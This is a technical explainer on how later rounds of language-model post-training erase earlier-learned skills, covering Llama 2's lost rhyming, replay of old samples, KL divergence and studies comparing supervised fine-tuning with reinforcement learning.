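# How later rounds of post-training erase skills that earlier rounds taught a language model

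## Training in rounds, and what it means to lose a skill

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers build one in two phases. Pretraining runs the network over a large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue the text with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a post-trained model answers "Paris".

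Post-training happens in many rounds, and each round starts from the weights the previous one produced. A later round can therefore weaken something an earlier round taught. In a standard example, Meta reported in 2023 that a new version of its Llama 2-Chat model rhymed worse than earlier versions. Researchers use "forgetting" to mean any decline, after later training, in something the model did well before, whether the ability is gone or only harder to bring out. A regression is a measured decline in one capability or behavior between two released versions or two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training).

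### The steps of a post-training pipeline

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer collects prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those responses. Most later pipelines follow the pattern of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Human contractors wrote the responses for its SFT data, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them written by other models.

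Writing a good answer is slow, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. The second step exploits this. Labelers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra output, to give each response a single score. The scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses translate into a predicted probability that a labeler would prefer the first:

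P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. If labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, their judgments do not determine how a score for a poem relates to a score for a proof.

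Once a developer has a reward model, the simplest way to improve the assistant is rejection sampling. The current model writes several responses to each prompt (10 to 30 is typical, according to Lambert), the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on the best ones. The method of choosing the best responses affects which prompts stay in the training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each. Taking the best response per prompt keeps all five prompts. Taking the five best responses overall keeps two for the third prompt, which scored 0.9 and 0.7, and none for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. If the fifth prompt were the only request for a poem, the training data for that pass would contain no poetry.

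Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. The model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A newer one, GRPO, scores each response against others that the model sampled for the same prompt. For mathematics or code, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer or runs the tests, rather than from a reward model. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just written, whereas SFT usually trains it on text from another source.

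Preference optimization again uses pairs of better and worse responses, but without a separate reward model. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the stage began. It measures how far training has raised the probability of the better response relative to the copy, subtracts the same quantity for the worse response, and trains the model to increase the difference. Because only the difference matters, the better response can become less probable, provided the worse one falls further. Lambert notes that this often happens.

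Few developers stop after one pass. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two steps can be repeated indefinitely, by collecting fresh comparisons on the best current model, training a new reward model on them and then training a new assistant. A round is one pass of collecting data, scoring it and updating the model, and successive rounds have similar objectives. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2. A stage is a part of the pipeline with its own objective. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through four stages: SFT on worked reasoning, a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT again on some 800,000 examples (about three quarters reasoning and one quarter general requests), and a last run of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with general preferences.

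Several recent pipelines train separate specialists from a common starting point and then distill them into one final model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Lambert describes this as trading depth for breadth, with fewer successive versions of one model and more models side by side. This leaves fewer successive rounds in which a model can forget skills, although the final distillation can also lose some.

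### Measuring how far a model has moved

Anyone who worries about side effects of an update needs a measure of how much the update changed the model. Counting changed weights is not much help, since a tiny change in the weights can alter behavior a lot and a large one can leave it alone. The usual measure compares output probabilities instead. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is

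KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a request for two lines of verse, and suppose that only two outcomes matter: the lines rhyme or they do not. The old model rhymes 50 percent of the time, the new one 10 percent. Then

KL(new‖old) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368

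KL(old‖new) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so it is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one. The gap between the two values widens as the skill disappears. If the new model rhymes only 1 percent of the time, KL(new‖old) rises to 0.637 and KL(old‖new) to 1.614. If it never rhymes, KL(new‖old) is ln 2, about 0.693, and KL(old‖new) is infinite.

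Reinforcement learning on language models commonly maximizes the reward minus a penalty, β · KL(new‖old), where "old" is a frozen reference copy of the model and the constant β sets the penalty's strength. KL in this order penalizes a model less for dropping a habit than KL in the reverse order would. The penalty is large when the new model does things the old one hardly ever did, but only modest when the new model abandons one of two things the old one did equally often. Training also computes the penalty only on the prompts it uses, so a round without requests for verse puts no KL penalty on bad verse, however large β is.

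### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is older than language models. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a one, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. Five passes later it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the old sums right.

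People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but gradually. In a 1959 study that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, subjects memorized pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded slowly. Researchers call the network's loss catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, because it is abrupt.

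McCloskey and Cohen, and Roger Ratcliff in a separate study a year later, traced this forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights. Each weight helps produce many answers, so the network doesn't store each sum separately. This sharing lets the network generalize to cases it has never seen, but it also means that adjusting the weights for one answer disturbs others.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how training on one skill can erase another. Suppose the model performs skill A correctly when u + v = 2 and skill B correctly when u = 3. It starts at u = 1 and v = 1, so it can do A but not B. Training on B alone moves u to 3 and leaves v at 1, because v has no effect on the error in B. Now u + v = 4, and the model can no longer do A. Training on A and B together would have reached u = 3 and v = −1, which works for both skills. The model lost A because it got no training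 signal about A while u was changing.

In post-training, the reward for a skill such as rhyming can disappear in the same way, either because no prompt in the current round calls for the skill or because the reward model scores good and bad performances the same. An update that damages rhyming then doesn't lower the reward, and no reward signal pushes later updates in that round to repair it. The skill may still survive, because an update that ignores rhyming may leave it unchanged or improve it by accident. For example, Tülu 3's last reinforcement learning stage used a narrow set of checkable tasks, mostly mathematics, but Lambert, who worked on the model, reports that it kept its abilities across a broad set of tests.

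The literature calls the underlying tension the stability–plasticity trade-off. Letting a model's weights change freely helps it learn quickly but may destroy skills it already had, while freezing them prevents both forgetting and learning. Continual learning is the field that studies training on a sequence of tasks. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as keeping the total expected error low over all tasks so far, while the data for the earlier ones are unavailable or hard to get. Ordinary training on the newest task minimizes only that task's share of the total.

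The addition experiment is a poor guide to how much a language model will lose, because that network had learned only its 17 sums. French describes later work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained networks on random samples from a highly structured domain and found that catastrophic interference then disappeared from later learning. A language model has had a vast amount of such training before post-training begins. Its losses should therefore be milder and more uneven than a fall from 100 percent to nothing, though how mild has to be measured.

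### Three situations that the literature often runs together

Papers on forgetting in language models describe at least three different situations, frequently under one heading.

In the first, a developer repeats rounds with one kind of objective. Llama 2-Chat is a typical example. The same team trains each version, the reward model changes only gradually, and much of the new training data consists of responses from a recent version of the model. The team also still has the data from earlier rounds, or could have kept it. The model tends to forget whatever the latest batch of data has few examples of.

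Rounds can also be successive stages with different objectives, such as SFT on conversations followed by reinforcement learning on code. A skill can then lose its training signal altogether when the new stage begins. InstructGPT is an early example. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model worse than the original GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it greatly by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Those abilities came from pretraining rather than an earlier stage of post-training, but here too a later stage with a different objective weakened them.

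In the third situation, someone else fine-tunes a finished model. For example, a company may adapt an open-weight model to its own documents, or a research group may teach one a new task. These outsiders normally have neither the original post-training data nor the reward model. Their own data are often narrow, and they may not test for anything beyond the task they care about. The TRACE benchmark comes close to this case. It trains models that have already been through alignment training on a series of new tasks, and Hou and colleagues report that the models lost general ability, instruction following and safety behavior.

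Hou and colleagues themselves show how easily the three are confused. Their survey reasonably observes that each round of updating risks eroding what earlier rounds established. The evidence it then gives comes from continued instruction tuning of models with one to seven billion parameters, from TRACE, and from InstructGPT's alignment tax. None of it tracks one developer's model through repeated rounds of the same procedure.

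Evidence from one situation may not apply to another. A large loss of skill after an outsider's SFT on a narrow dataset does not establish that a laboratory's fifth round of reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own responses and a KL penalty, will do similar damage. Likewise, if a laboratory keeps every skill intact by mixing old data into each new round, those skills may still be lost when someone without the old data trains the model further.

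## Llama 2's lost rhymes and the replay of earlier samples

Meta's Llama 2-Chat is a family of chat models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 27,540 examples written by hired annotators. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one of them, a poem in rhyming couplets about the first ten chemical elements. So the models had seen at least some rhymed verse before the first round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

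Five rounds followed, and Meta called the resulting versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators compared more than 1.4 million pairs of responses in weekly batches, and each batch let Meta train better reward models and collect more prompts. Up to V4 the team used only rejection sampling. After that it also ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model.

For each prompt, the most recent 70-billion-parameter model generated K samples, and the best reward model available at the time selected one. The smaller models did no sampling and were trained on these selected responses.

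Through V3, Meta took those responses only from the previous version, so V3 learned from V2's samples alone. The method worked well on average. After V3, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, with Meta's own reward models as judges. But V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines.

Touvron and colleagues found this by reading the model's output. They don't report how many poems they read or how often the rhymes failed, and although they write of "some capabilities", they name no lost skill besides rhyming. For later versions they added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds, including those behind V1 and V2. Mixing old data into new training is called replay. They report considerable improvement and consider the problem effectively solved, but give no figures. Later versions also had newer preference data and reward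 models, so even counting rhymes before and after the change would not have isolated the effect of the old samples.

### Data or weights

McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its sums because new training overwrote its weights, but Llama 2 may have lost its rhymes for a different reason. In a passage on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's responses are, Touvron and colleagues mention "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". Taken literally, this means that V3 was a fresh copy of the base model trained on V2's selected responses, rather than V2 with further training. In that case, V3 would have rhymed badly because those responses rhymed badly or included too little verse.

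This reading rests on one sentence, and other passages fit it less well. The paper also describes "iterative model updates", which sounds like continued training of one model, and "base model" could mean either the pretrained model or the one after SFT. The success of the fix doesn't settle the matter, because old samples would improve the training data for a fresh copy and would also help a continuously trained model keep its earlier skills.

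*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes training a model in successive passes, with 2,048 samples per pass, each the best of 32 by reward. When the researchers combine this with a method against forgetting, they collect the selected samples from these passes and use them to fine-tune the starting checkpoint. The intermediate models can then pass skills to the final one only through the text they wrote.

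If the loss of rhyme comes from the training data, a developer can catch it before training the next version by counting rhymes in the selected poems. Overwritten weights can cause the same loss even when the training data looks fine, so the developer still has to test the new model.

### How a slight bias adds up

Selection could wear down a skill over several rounds even if no weights carry over. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90 percent of the SFT model's poems rhyme, which is odds of 9 to 1. The reward model gives slightly higher scores to poems that don't rhyme, perhaps because they read more naturally, so an unrhymed poem is 1.5 times as likely to be selected as a rhymed one. Among the selected poems, the odds of rhyme are 9/1.5 = 6 to 1, or 85.7 percent. If each version reproduces the share of rhymes in its training set, the odds fall to 4 to 1 (80 percent) after the second selection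 and 2.67 to 1 (72.7 percent) after the third.

If the developer trains the third version on all three selected sets in equal parts, the share of rhymes is the average of 85.7, 80 and 72.7 percent, or about 79.5 percent. The table shows both policies for two more rounds.

| Version | Newest samples only | All selected sets pooled from the third version on |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85.7% | 85.7% |
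| Second | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Third | 72.7% | 79.5% |
| Fourth | 64.0% | 77.6% |
| Fifth | 54.2% | 76.1% |

Pooling greatly slows the decline but does not stop it, because every new set still comes from a biased selection. It also can't restore the original 90 percent, since even the oldest set has been through one selection.

The gain from pooling depends on how the developer selects the samples. Keeping the winners of each round, as in the table, guarantees that old samples stay in the pool. A developer might instead combine all the old and new candidates and keep only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which applies the same bias a second time. If the bias again favors unrhymed poems by odds of 1.5, the share of rhymed poems falls from 79.5 percent to 72.1 percent, slightly worse than without pooling. Meta's description, "top-performing samples from all prior iterations", fits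 either procedure.

### Whether top-scoring samples can protect a skill the reward ignores

Meta used reward model scores to choose which old samples to replay, which is odd if the reward model had failed to detect that rhymes were disappearing. The fix most likely worked because the samples came from V1, when most poems still rhymed, and the scores contributed little. If the reward doesn't depend on rhyme, a selected poem from V1 is as likely to rhyme as any other poem from V1. Replay then protects the skill as long as old samples get a fixed share of the data, and fails if they must outscore newer ones to be included.

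Meta's reward model may well have given nearly the same score to a poem with a missed rhyme as to one without. Touvron and colleagues tested the final helpfulness model on pairs of responses that annotators had compared. It gave the annotators' choice the higher score 80.7 percent of the time when one response was significantly better, but only 54.7 percent of the time, little better than chance, when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. A missed rhyme in an otherwise good poem could easily fall into this second group.

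The model ChatGLM had a similar loss. After SFT it answered "who are you?" with its name, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) offers two possible causes: the prompts in the two stages differed, or the reward model could not detect such a small detail. The paper proposes adding next-token training on supervised examples to the reinforcement learning, alongside the KL penalty. These examples contain the right answer, so this training does not rely on the reward model to detect it. For Llama 2, the same approach would have meant continuing to train on the rhymed poems that annotators wrote.

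Another approach spreads the replayed samples across skills. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a 176-billion-parameter model with PPO and set aside 1,704 test examples from the SFT stage to check for forgetting. With ordinary PPO, the model's win rate against its SFT predecessor on these examples dropped significantly during training. Their method groups the training prompts by meaning, so that algebra problems and résumés, for instance, should land in different clusters. It then trains on the highest-scoring responses from each cluster alongside PPO. They report that this preserved performance on the SFT test examples.

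With clustering, a poem never has to outscore a piece of code to be replayed. Comparing scores across tasks is risky, because Peng and colleagues found that their reward model's scores for code and for question answering had noticeably different distributions. The reward model's scores still determine which poems are selected within the poetry cluster, so a bias against rhyme would still have an effect. But the bias would apply only once, because the model from before RLHF wrote all the replayed responses. In the example above, this would hold the replayed poems at 85.7 percent in every round.

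### Tests of replay with a reliable checker

Better measurements of replay come from mathematics, logic and programming, where a program can check the answer. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the order in which a model is trained on its own samples. They ran GRPO on small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) and saved every response that scored above the average for its prompt. Then they fine-tuned two fresh copies of the starting model on these responses, one in the order the run had produced them and the other in random order. Each copy was trained on the responses once, with the same settings.

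Forgetting here is each test problem's best success rate at any checkpoint so far minus its current success rate. In all six combinations of model and subject, the copy trained in the original order had forgotten more by the end than the copy trained in shuffled order. The largest gap was for a Llama model on programming, which lost 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The original-order copy also had a lower final success rate, 53.2 percent against 57.0. A model can therefore forget solutions that are in its training data if it saw them early and later samples differ.

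A developer can't shuffle in samples that don't exist yet, but can replay old ones. Shen and colleagues repeated the ordered training and added an equally large batch of earlier successful responses to every batch. They drew a random prompt first and then one of its saved responses, so that prompts with many stored solutions weren't replayed more often than others. Forgetting fell by 0.8 to 6.9 points across all six cases, and the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts rose in all of them. Success on a single attempt rose in three cases and fell by up to 2.6 points in the other three. Replay also reduced forgetting when they used it in reinforcement learning itself, where single-attempt success was about the same as without replay, or higher.

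These experiments follow one training run, whereas Llama 2's loss appeared between versions. *SyncLoop* (2025), which trains a model on mathematics in repeated rounds with new problems each time, provides a closer comparison. The first-round model got about 8 percent of the first round's problems completely wrong. The second-round model got more of those problems completely wrong and fewer fully correct.

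When a checker can verify solutions, replay can also target the tasks on which a model has gotten worse. *One to More, More to One* (2026) trains software agents in rounds and retests the previous round's tasks after each one. It then fine-tunes the agent on its own earlier solutions that passed verification, and sets how many to replay for each task based on the agent's current success on that task. ReMind, the method in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), revisits problems the model had already mastered during training. It measures the share of attempts that succeed, so it can detect a partial decline before the model fails a problem outright.

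None of these methods could have used Llama 2's reward model as its checker, because the reward model's scores barely reflected a decline in rhyming, if at all. A simple program can roughly check rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. Tone, humor and tact are harder to check, and a developer may have nothing better for them than old samples and human readers.

### The comparison with game-playing agents

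Touvron and colleagues compare their fix to two projects that trained agents to play StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight. In self-play, an agent improves by playing against itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about one of these projects, uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate a problem with self-play. An agent that favors rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, and eventually rock again. Each strategy beats the last, but the agent forgets how to beat older ones and makes no lasting progress. One remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions of the agent.

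Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the difference by recording each agent's win rate against the past version of itself it did worst against, averaged over training. Pure self-play scored 46 percent, and methods that included past opponents scored about 70 percent. Again, the overall score didn't reveal the forgetting, because pure self-play was rated nearly as high as the best of the other methods on the usual measure of playing strength, with 1,519 points against 1,540.

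*Growing Up Together*, by Synnaeve, Gehring and colleagues, describes the second project, which is a looser match. The project also used self-play with a population of agents, but its main idea was to give the agents finer control over their units as training went on.

The analogy does not extend to the reward. In StarCraft, an agent that has forgotten how to beat an old opponent loses games to it, and each loss lowers its reward. Llama 2's earlier versions only supplied examples, so nothing in V4's training would have directly penalized it for writing worse poems than V1.

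Meta did compare each new model with its predecessor, by having annotators compare responses from both in the next round. This tested the models on fresh prompts without a separate evaluation, and Touvron and colleagues call it a last check that the new model had not regressed. The check can reveal a general decline, but it is likely to miss the loss of a single skill. Suppose 1 percent of prompts ask for poems, and the new model wins 10 percent of those comparisons and 55 percent of all the others. Its overall win rate is still about 54.5 percent, which looks like a clear improvement. Annotators would have had to sort the results by type of request to notice that the poems had got worse.

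### From Llama 3 to controlled studies of repeated rounds

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds, each consisting of SFT and then DPO. Rejection sampling still supplied much of the SFT data, but the most recent model no longer had to write all of it. The responses usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, and for some prompts from the best checkpoint for a particular capability. Meta also trained a separate code expert and used it to write responses to coding prompts. If one version had become worse at something, another could supply the examples for it. (Later methods go further and let an old checkpoint act as teacher, scoring the new model's output token by token.)

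Meta carried old data forward selectively. Each round's reward model trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches because they were closer to the current model's output. A classifier sorted the SFT examples by topic, and Meta adjusted the mixture in every round to do well on a wide range of benchmarks. In the mixture Meta reported, code made up 14.9 percent of the examples and very long documents only 0.11 percent. At each stage Meta also averaged the weights of models trained on different data or with different settings.

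Selecting examples by score also caused trouble in Llama 3. Earlier versions of the model graded coding examples for correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only those with a perfect score. Benchmark results got worse because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest problems until they passed, which brought those problems back into the data.

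Meta published no experiment that separates the effects of these choices. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports one on a much smaller scale, with a 410-million-parameter assistant and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. It compares ways of carrying data and models from one round to the next, over four rounds and in most cases with eight repetitions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges and supplied the "gold" score, the study's measure of true quality. The study is about overoptimization, in which a model's score from the small reward model rises but its gold score does not. The gold score is a single average, so it would miss a lost skill, as Meta's averages did.

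Pooling all the preference data worked best. Much of the advantage probably came from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the newest batch. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from every round but kept the total amount of data constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest data alone. The pooled comparisons also trained the reward model, not the assistant. This replay could still indirectly help an assistant keep a skill if the reward model's training set retains old comparisons in which annotators chose the better-rhymed poem.

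Results also depended on which weights each round started from. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, although it discards whatever the assistant learned in earlier rounds, except what the reward model passes on. Continuing from the latest assistant worked worst. Those assistants became overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. This improved results steadily from round to round but could not rescue the most overoptimized runs. For most methods, gains flattened after three rounds.

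## Why a skill fades when the reward does not cover it

Without replay, every update in a round depends only on that round's prompts and rewards. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the current loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Because all prompts share these weights, the model's answers to other prompts change as well. For a small step of size η, the loss on an old task changes by approximately

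change in old loss ≈ −η · (g_new · g_old)

where g_new and g_old are the gradients of the new and old losses, and the brackets hold their inner product. The old skill improves if the gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposing ones. Training on new data alone never computes g_old, so it has no way to avoid the harmful steps.

In the toy model with two weights, u and v, skill A needs u + v = 2 and skill B needs u = 3. Training on B alone starts from u = 1 and v = 1, and each loss is half the squared error. When u reaches 2, B's loss pushes it up with a strength of 1. If training included A's loss, that loss would push u down equally hard, so the two pushes would cancel. It would also lower v, which would let u rise later without harm to A. Without A's loss, u continues to 3.

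In reinforcement learning, training can stop maintaining a skill even while the skill's prompts stay in the training set. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group, so a prompt contributes nothing to the update if all its responses are right or all are wrong, as Shen and colleagues point out. If a model answers a prompt correctly 99 percent of the time, all the responses in a group of eight will be right 92 percent of the time, so the prompt rarely affects training. If the success rate drifts down to 50 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups are all right or all wrong, and training can restore the skill. But if other updates push the success rate close to zero, nearly every group is all wrong, and the prompt again contributes almost nothing. The model then can't relearn the answer until it happens to produce it.

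A rising average can hide these losses. In the ordered training by Shen and colleagues, the average success rate of the Llama model that lost 12.4 points on programming still rose by 29.4 points, because the model had gained 41.8 points when each problem is counted at its highest success rate.

### Learning from outside answers or from the model's own

How far an update moves the model depends partly on who wrote the training responses. If p(y) is the probability of response y in the SFT data and π(y) its probability under the model, the SFT loss is

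−Σ p(y) · ln π(y) = KL(p‖π) + H(p)

where H(p), the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes KL(p‖π), the forward KL, which has the target first. It is large whenever the model gives a very low probability to something in the data, so SFT pulls the model toward the data even if the original model would almost never have written such responses.

In reinforcement learning with a reward r(y) and a KL penalty of strength β toward the starting model π₀, the best attainable model is

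π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximizing the reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*), the reverse KL, which has the trained model first. This target only reweights the starting model's own responses. With β = 0.5, for example, a correct response with reward 1 becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable relative to a wrong response with reward 0 as it was before. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, cautions that the equivalence is exact only if training includes the KL penalty.

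Even without a penalty, training on the model's own responses tends to keep it close to where it started. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in full sentences 40 percent of the time, correctly in a bulleted list 10 percent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Removing the wrong answers leaves 80 percent sentences and 20 percent lists, which gives a KL(new‖old) of ln 2, or 0.69. SFT on another model's correct answers, all of them lists, would instead lead to 100 percent lists and a KL of ln 10, or 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has more than three times the KL and no longer answers in full sentences.

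Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that keeping only a model's correct responses always gives the distribution with the smallest KL(new‖old) of all fully correct distributions. They also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting one. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy those conditions.

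Training on correct demonstrations can damage existing skills because the demonstrations also teach a style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier that outputs a single token. When the classifier fits the style of new, correct examples, the boundary between answers can shift and disrupt predictions it had already learned. Lambert cites a much larger effect in a visual navigation task, where researchers trained a model on absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it on left and right. SFT cut its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 1.3 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 percent.

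Reverse KL can preserve old knowledge better than forward KL, contrary to a common intuition. Forward KL penalizes a model for missing any part of the target, so it should preserve variety, whereas reverse KL lets a model concentrate on a few good responses. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bell curves, one standing for old knowledge and another for a new task. Each model was trained until its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9. A model with only one curve had to move it off the old knowledge, and it lost slightly less overlap there under forward KL (0.64) than under reverse KL (0.70), as the intuition predicts. A model with two curves, one of them already covering the old knowledge, lost 0.12 under forward KL and almost nothing under reverse KL. Forward KL moved probability away from the old curve, while reverse KL moved the spare curve to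 the new task.

Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-curve model because they can already produce many kinds of response. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was farther from the spare curve. This suggests that on-policy training protects old skills best when the model can already do something close to the new task.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

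Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using the same training prompts for both. They trained the model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, tried dozens of combinations of settings, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The SFT answers for mathematics and science came from stronger models. GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, improved the new skill while scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting, most of all when the model was trained on mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference.

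To find out what predicts forgetting, researchers used a task small enough for hundreds of runs. They trained a three-layer network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of answers could score 100 percent. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. KL(old‖new), measured on the digits alone, predicted this loss with an R² of 0.96, meaning a fitted curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation. KL(new‖old) reached 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in the network's internal activations reached about 0.5.

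The KL relationship held for both SFT and reinforcement learning. When the researchers used SFT to train the network on the correct labels closest in KL to its original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Individual updates that caused a larger KL change on the digits, the new task, also tended to point more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

For the language models, the same kind of fit gave a lower R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in the measurements. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as KL from the starting model grew. Larger models lost less in that study, but Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off for SFT in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion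 parameters.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its smaller KL. It trains on the model's current responses, and it uses wrong responses as negative examples, making them less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four training methods on the science questions.

| | Current model's own responses | Fixed responses from elsewhere |
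|---|---|---|
| With negative examples | GRPO | SimPO |
| Correct examples only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to repeatedly fine-tuning the model on whichever of its latest responses are correct, so it uses no negative examples. It still forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, a form of preference optimization that needs no frozen reference copy, does use negative examples, but it forgot about as much as SFT. Negative examples therefore don't explain why GRPO forgets less than SFT, at least on this task. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also reached the same accuracy as the others with much smaller KL.

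Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. They traced the unchanged weights to a 16-bit number format, which rounded small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed just as well.

### A weaker correlation with KL

Chen and colleagues also found that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but their results cast doubt on KL as the explanation. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge, or an arithmetic game, then tested them on the two tasks they had not been trained on, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The SFT responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points; a negative drop is an improvement.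 REINFORCE is an older algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not compare each response with its group's average.

| Model and training task | SFT (gain / drop) | REINFORCE (gain / drop) | GRPO (gain / drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
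| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less than those trained with GRPO, but they forgot little, so GRPO's comparison of answers within a group can't be the main protection against forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

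Chen and colleagues then measured KL(old‖new) on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues had done. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, which gives an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. GRPO on the arithmetic game moved a small Llama model by a KL of 70.6 with no loss of other skills. SFT on knowledge questions moved a small Qwen model by only 3.0, yet the model lost 14.0 points on other skills. KL separated GRPO from SFT within each task, but it ranked different kinds of SFT poorly. In four of six comparisons, the kind with the larger KL caused less forgetting.

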